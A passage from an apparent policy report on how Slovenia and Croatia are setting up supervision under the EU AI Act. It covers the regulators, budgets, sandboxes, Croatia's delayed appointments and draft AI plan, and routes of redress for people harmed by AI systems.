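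AKOS promised to prepare by setting up a separate AI unit, according to its *The Agency takes on competences in the field of artificial intelligence*. Under the act, the state budget funds the AI work of AKOS, the Bank of Slovenia and the Insurance Supervision Agency at whatever level they need to do it effectively, but the act gives no figure. GZS had complained that the draft did not cover existing staff and equipment or the cost of adding more, and the final wording does not really answer that complaint. It also makes AKOS depend on the government's annual budget for this work, which gives the government a less direct way to influence AKOS than issuing instructions.

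AKOS is also responsible for the regulatory sandbox. It must invite proposals for the sandbox's subject and choose partly by the number of similar proposals, the expected benefit to society and the level of risk. The ministry can instead set the subject itself if it considers that in the public interest. At a data protection conference in 2026, AKOS's Igor Žorga still described sandboxes as a plan, according to AKOS (2026). As in Hungary, having only a plan does not yet breach EU law.

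### One regulator or five?

The case for dividing the work is that each regulator already knows its field. The Bank of Slovenia understands how banks lend, and the Insurance Supervision Agency understands how insurers set prices. A new agency would have to learn both from the beginning. EU law also favours some division, because it by default makes financial supervisors responsible for AI in financial services and requires an independent body to supervise AI used by the police and the courts.

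GZS did not accept that this justified five authorities. It expected them to duplicate work, respond slowly and interpret the same rules differently. Each would need its own technical equipment and its own AI specialists, who are scarce and hard to attract to the public sector, so a small country would in effect pay for the same expertise five times.

The final act partly meets these objections. AKOS must convene a council of the five authorities at least every three months to keep their supervision consistent, and must run a single enquiry point for small companies, local authorities and the public. GZS had asked for both. The council should help with conflicting interpretations, but it cannot overrule a member and does not address the shortage of specialists. GZS's proposal to bring in outside experts from universities and companies would have helped more with the shortage, as long as the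 experts were not judging their own clients or competitors.

Five is also a fairly low number by European standards, given that Ireland named 15. Slovenia kept it low by making AKOS responsible for the AI in all the regulated products on its list, from toys to medical devices, instead of leaving it to each product's regulator. Expertise looks weakest here, because a telecoms regulator will have to judge whether the AI in a diagnostic device is safe. AKOS must consult the inspectors who know such devices, but it makes the decision. The arrangement depends on AKOS hiring well before August 2028, when the duties for these products begin.

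### How officials describe the risks

Slovenian ministers have mostly presented AI as a way to improve competitiveness and public services. The stated aims of the bill the government adopted in August 2025 were to promote innovation and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, according to the Government of Slovenia's *164th regular session of the Government of the Republic of Slovenia*. These aims closely follow those of the AI Act. None of the ministers' statements addresses the most capable models, over which Slovenian authorities have little power.

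That bill also allowed for an AI ethics commissioner, which GZS had supported as a source of advice and warnings rather than punishment. The final act replaced the post with a five-member National Council for Ethics in AI, with experts in law, ethics, technology and social science. The government appoints them for five years after a public call by the ministry. The council can issue opinions on any social or ethical question about AI and must publish an annual report, so it could discuss the most capable models. The members are independent but unpaid apart from travel costs, and the ministry funds the council, so it may struggle to do much research of its own.

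The Information Commissioner's office has given the most specific official account of risk. In *Uporaba umetne inteligence*, a presentation to public-sector auditors, Pika Šarf (2026), who leads the office's AI work, gave examples of systems that are hard to classify. One was a general-purpose system that encourages a person to stop taking prescribed medicine, eat too little or commit suicide. Šarf asked whether this could count as a banned practice. The Commissioner can already act against banned practices, but many chatbots come under the AI Office instead.

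IRCAI's work on risk has also focused on existing harms. In 2024, it studied gender bias in language models with UNESCO and found that one model described women in domestic roles four times as often as men. A hiring tool built on such a model could easily reproduce the bias, so the finding is directly relevant to what AKOS will have to check.

Niko Gamulin, a machine-learning specialist who became acting head of the government's information security office in June 2026, is more sceptical of regulation. In an interview with the journalist Petra Janša (2026), *Ko končamo razpravo o tehnologiji A, razvijalci že uporabljajo tehnologijo C*, he judged the AI Act by whether it stops attackers or only hinders people who still follow the rules. The title is about speed, since developers have moved on to another technology by the time officials have finished debating the first. His test is sensible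 for cybersecurity law, because criminals ignore documentation requirements. It is less fair to the AI Act, most of which is about companies that intend to obey the law but may still harm people. For example, requiring a company to test a hiring tool for bias before selling it could well prevent harm.

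## Croatia: the digital ministry and the delayed choice of supervisors

Croatia has a ministry in charge of AI policy and a draft plan to spend more than €900 million on AI, but it is well behind Hungary and Slovenia in deciding who will enforce the AI Act. On 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute found neither a market surveillance authority nor a notifying authority in Croatia. By early December there was still no sign that the country had appointed either one or adopted an implementing law.

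### Who leads AI policy

The Ministry of Justice, Public Administration and Digital Transformation, under its minister, Damir Habijan, leads Croatia's AI policy. In September 2024, the Central State Office for the Development of Digital Society represented Croatia on the EU's AI Board. The government had already moved the office's work into the ministry, so the Board was probably still using the old name.

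Bernard Gršić, who had run the office, became one of the ministry's state secretaries, the rank below minister. Vlada Republike Hrvatske's *Prijedlog zakona o provedbi Uredbe (EU) 2022/2065* (2024), a government bill on online platforms, lists him among those due to present it to parliament. The equivalent list in Vlada Republike Hrvatske's *Konačni prijedlog zakona o provedbi Uredbe (EU) br. 2024/900* (2026), a January 2026 bill on political advertising, does not include him. It lists Ivan Crnčec, Vedrana Šimundža Nikolić, Sanjin Rukavina and Fadila Bahović, and it is unclear which of the four, if any, is responsible for AI. Ivan Lakoš, a ministry official, has spoken publicly about the AI plan. The Ministry of Science, Education and Youth also does some of the work, mainly on computing and research, and Hrvoje Meštrić speaks for it on these subjects.

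### A national plan awaiting adoption

Croatia has not yet adopted a national AI strategy. On 16 October 2026, Habijan presented a draft plan running to 2032 and an action plan running to 2028. The draft plan involved 133 people from 55 institutions and more than 80 meetings, according to *Habijan predstavio Nacionalni plan za razvoj umjetne inteligencije* (2026) by the public broadcaster HRT. A 30-day public consultation followed. On 25 November, Lakoš said it was over and that he expected the plan to be adopted soon, according to Poslovni dnevnik's *Hrvatska planira uložiti gotovo milijardu eura u AI*. It will be Croatia's first national AI plan, about six years after Hungary's.

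The October draft put total investment at €932.1 million, of which €382.1 million would pay for the 33 measures in the action plan. Most of the money is for research, innovation and business. About €139 million of the action plan's budget would go to computing and data, including a large language model for Croatian. The ministry also wants to train 10,000 teachers, 7,000 other citizens and 5,000 civil servants by 2028.

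The plan sets aside €39 million for an "AI factory", a publicly supported computing centre within a European network. Meštrić warned that rising equipment prices would require more, and Croatia is still negotiating with its European partners over how to finance it. Croatia has also committed €10 million to the Polish-led consortium for a larger centre, to which Hungary promised €500 million.

Two of the planned uses will need supervision. *Hrvatska planira uložiti 932 milijuna eura u umjetnu inteligenciju* (Menčik, 2026) describes an assistant for e-Građani, the state's online services portal, and tools to support judges and prosecutors. If the assistant is a chatbot, the AI Act's transparency duties will apply to it. A tool that helps a judge research the facts or apply the law is high-risk under the Act, though one that only schedules hearings is not. The ministry that runs the courts could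 therefore be buying such tools while still deciding who should inspect them. The Act's independence rule for AI in the courts prevents the ministry from appointing itself as the inspector.

### The seven fundamental-rights authorities

Croatia did better with the first appointments the AI Act required. It notified the Commission of its fundamental-rights authorities on 5 December 2024, about a month late, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced MPUDT designation of competent authorities*. The Ministry of Justice, Public Administration and Digital Transformation's *List of competent authorities under Artificial Inteligence Act notified* names seven bodies. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

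| Authority | A case it might look into |
|---|---|
| Ombudswoman | A benefits system that treats one ethnic group worse |
| Ombudswoman for Children | School software that marks pupils unfairly |
| Ombudswoman for Gender Equality | A hiring tool that marks down women |
| Ombudswoman for Persons with Disabilities | Interview software that misjudges people with a speech impairment |
| Personal Data Protection Agency (AZOP) | A credit-scoring system fed with data that the bank had no right to use |
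| State Electoral Commission | A system designed to influence how people vote |
| Agency for Electronic Media | A system that a broadcaster uses to target election messages |

The last of these has since become the Agency for Media, as HAKOM, Croatia's telecoms regulator, notes.

These bodies' requests for documents now go through the market surveillance authority, which Croatia doesn't have, so their appointment gives them less power than it seems to. This has little effect for now, because companies don't yet have to produce most of those documents. It will matter from December 2027 unless Croatia has appointed a supervisor by then.

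Their older powers don't depend on the AI Act. AZOP's are the strongest, since data protection law lets it demand information from an employer, order the employer to stop using applicants' data unlawfully and impose fines. The ombudswomen can investigate and make recommendations, but they can't fine anyone. AZOP could already stop some hiring tools in practice if the problem lay in how they used personal data. It would find it much harder to act against a tool that processed data lawfully but was badly tested.

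### The implementing law

The government scheduled the AI Act's implementing law for the first quarter of 2026 in the programme of EU-related laws that it sent to parliament on 29 January (Vlada Republike Hrvatske, *Prijedlog plana usklađivanja zakonodavstva Republike Hrvatske s pravnom stečevinom Europske unije*, 2026). The digital ministry was to prepare the law. It was not in place by the end of that quarter, and the June count still showed no authorities.

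The programme does not say which bodies the law would appoint, and in the presentation that HRT reported, Habijan gave no reason for the delay. The ministry's workload is one plausible cause. It was responsible for eight of the 38 laws due that quarter, including changes to the criminal code and criminal procedure, which a justice minister would naturally put first. The Digital Omnibus may also have contributed to the delay later in the year, because it changed the division of work between national supervisors and the AI Office. It can't explain why Croatia missed the original deadline in August 2025, because the Commission had not yet proposed it.

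Waiting has some advantages. Slovenia's 2025 act already contains an AI literacy standard that the EU has dropped, and it gives tasks to a ministry that no longer exists. A Croatian law drafted now could take account of the Omnibus from the start. Most of the supervisor's work also will not begin until December 2027.

A new supervisor needs time to hire people and learn the subject, and Croatia's last comparable bill moved slowly through parliament. The government submitted its bill on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in August 2024, and parliament was still considering it in March 2025. If an AI bill reached parliament in January 2027 and moved at the same speed, the supervisor would have perhaps five months to prepare for the high-risk duties. Croatia also can't fine companies under the AI Act until it sets its own penalty rules, normally in the same law.

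### Will HAKOM get the job?

The most likely contact point is HAKOM, the Regulatory Authority for Network Industries, which regulates telecoms, post and railways. Two pieces of evidence connect it with AI supervision.

HAKOM's representatives visited Slovenia in 2026, where AKOS explained how it works as contact point and market surveillance authority. They discussed staffing, technical problems and how to set up a regulatory sandbox. AKOS described the purpose as exchanging experience on establishing new tasks. The visit suggests that HAKOM expected some part in AI supervision, since it would otherwise have had little reason to ask about these subjects. But AKOS did not say that HAKOM would get the role, and HAKOM may have been preparing for a possibility or for a smaller part.

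The other is HAKOM's work on online platforms. The implementing text published by Hrvatski sabor (2025), the Croatian parliament, makes HAKOM the Digital Services Coordinator, so it coordinates the other national authorities involved. HAKOM's annual report for 2025 combined the complaints, orders and information requests they all handled, according to HAKOM's *Publication of the Report is an Obligation of Digital Services Coordinators* (2026). Serving as the single point of contact under the AI Act takes much the same skills, and Slovenia gave both jobs to AKOS.

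But the government doesn't always choose HAKOM for digital matters. The Agency for Media is the national contact point for the EU's rules on political advertising, and the digital ministry was also in charge of that law. The ministry could also follow Hungary and keep AI supervision within the government.

Even if HAKOM becomes the contact point, it probably won't supervise everything. By default, EU law assigns supervision of AI in regulated products to the authorities that already check those products, and supervision of AI in banking to the financial supervisors. AZOP is the obvious candidate for AI used by the police, border control and the courts, because it already has the independence that the AI Act requires. HAKOM would then be competing mainly to supervise AI in hiring, education and public benefits, along with the transparency rules, and most of these subjects would be new to it.

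### What companies must do anyway

The AI Act applies directly in Croatia, so companies can't wait for a national law. In *Akt o umjetnoj inteligenciji*, Fišić (2026) told readers of the newspaper Jutarnji list that the bans cover companies that only use a purchased tool as well as those that build it. Employers, banks, insurers and media companies can all have duties under the Act. Fišić advised them to first identify what each system is used for, because a cheap, simple program that filters CVs can be high-risk, while an expensive language model used for something harmless is not.

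A Zagreb firm that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, would already have to comply with the bans, the literacy duty and the disclosure rule for chatbots. If it were unsure whether a feature that analyses candidates' voices counted as banned emotion recognition, it would have no Croatian supervisor to ask and couldn't yet test the feature in a Croatian sandbox.

Although Croatia has no supervisor yet, AKOS or the Information Commissioner can act against the firm if it sells the tool in Slovenia. A future Croatian authority probably couldn't fine the firm for what it did before national penalties existed, but it could order changes to a tool that remained on sale. The firm has good reason to keep records now, since it may have to explain the tool's design in 2027.

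The lack of a notifying authority matters to fewer companies. Without one, Croatia can't approve its own certifiers under the AI Act, so a Croatian maker of, say, AI for medical scans would have to use a certifier from another member state. This may cost more and take longer, but it doesn't keep the product off the market.

### What someone harmed can do

An applicant in Zagreb who thinks that a hiring tool marked her down for being a woman can go to the Ombudswoman for Gender Equality, complain to AZOP about the use of her data or sue, but she can't complain to a Croatian supervisor under the AI Act. In tportal's *Tko je kriv kad AI napravi štetu?* (2026), the lawyer Ema Menđušić Škugor says that the supplier, the company using the system, the user or several of them together may be liable, and that proving fault could be so complicated that expert witnesses become central to the case. A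 supervisor would help most with proving fault, because it can obtain data and source code that an individual could hardly afford to fight for.

The new ban on "nudification" tools, which make sexual images of people without their consent, is a more urgent test of Croatian supervision. Two days after the ban began, *EU zabranjuje alate za AI "svlačenje"*, an article on the Croatian technology site Bug.hr, asked who would impose the fines in Croatia and where victims should turn.

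Who can act depends on whom the victim wants to stop. Croatian criminal law has punished the misuse of such images for five years, so she can report the person who made or spread one to the police. She can complain to HAKOM about a platform that leaves the image online. If the tool is part of a very large platform, as the chatbot Grok is on X, the AI Office supervises it. But if a small company built the app on another company's model, a national authority has to act, and Croatia has none that can start the case. The Commission has tried to act against such apps through app stores. On the day the ban began, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store and others whether nudification apps were available through their services.

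### What the Commission can do

The Commission can open an infringement procedure against Croatia, but it can't appoint a Croatian supervisor or take over the supervisor's ordinary cases. The procedure starts with a formal letter and continues with a reasoned opinion before any court case. In July 2024 the Commission opened cases against Croatia and five other states whose coordinators under the Digital Services Act were missing or lacked the necessary powers. The Croatian government sent its bill to parliament about five weeks later, which suggests that a formal letter can speed up legislation, though the drafting must have begun earlier.

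A fine is a more distant threat, because the Court would normally have to rule against Croatia twice before imposing one, which would take years. The Court can fine a state in its first judgment only for failing to write a directive into national law, and the AI Act is a regulation. *Неколико европских земаља и даље нема тијела за надзор вјештачке интелигенције*, a report by the Bosnian Serb broadcaster RTRS based on Euractiv, found in August 2026 that several EU countries still had no supervisor. The Commission is short of staff for AI and may not want to pursue all of them at once.

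### Habijan on risk

Habijan's main public message about risk is that people must remain at the centre of AI. When he presented the plan, HRT reported, he said that AI should help people make decisions rather than replace them, and that its use must rest on data protection, security, responsibility and respect for citizens' rights. He also thought that Croatia was not yet using AI's full potential. His position is closer to the Slovenian ministers' view than to Tanács's warnings in Hungary.

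The principle is sound for the courts, where a defendant is entitled to a decision by a judge. It is hard to apply, though, because a judge with a long list of cases may come to sign whatever the software suggests without deciding the case. Preventing this takes training, time to check the suggestions, and somebody outside the ministry who looks at how judges use the software.
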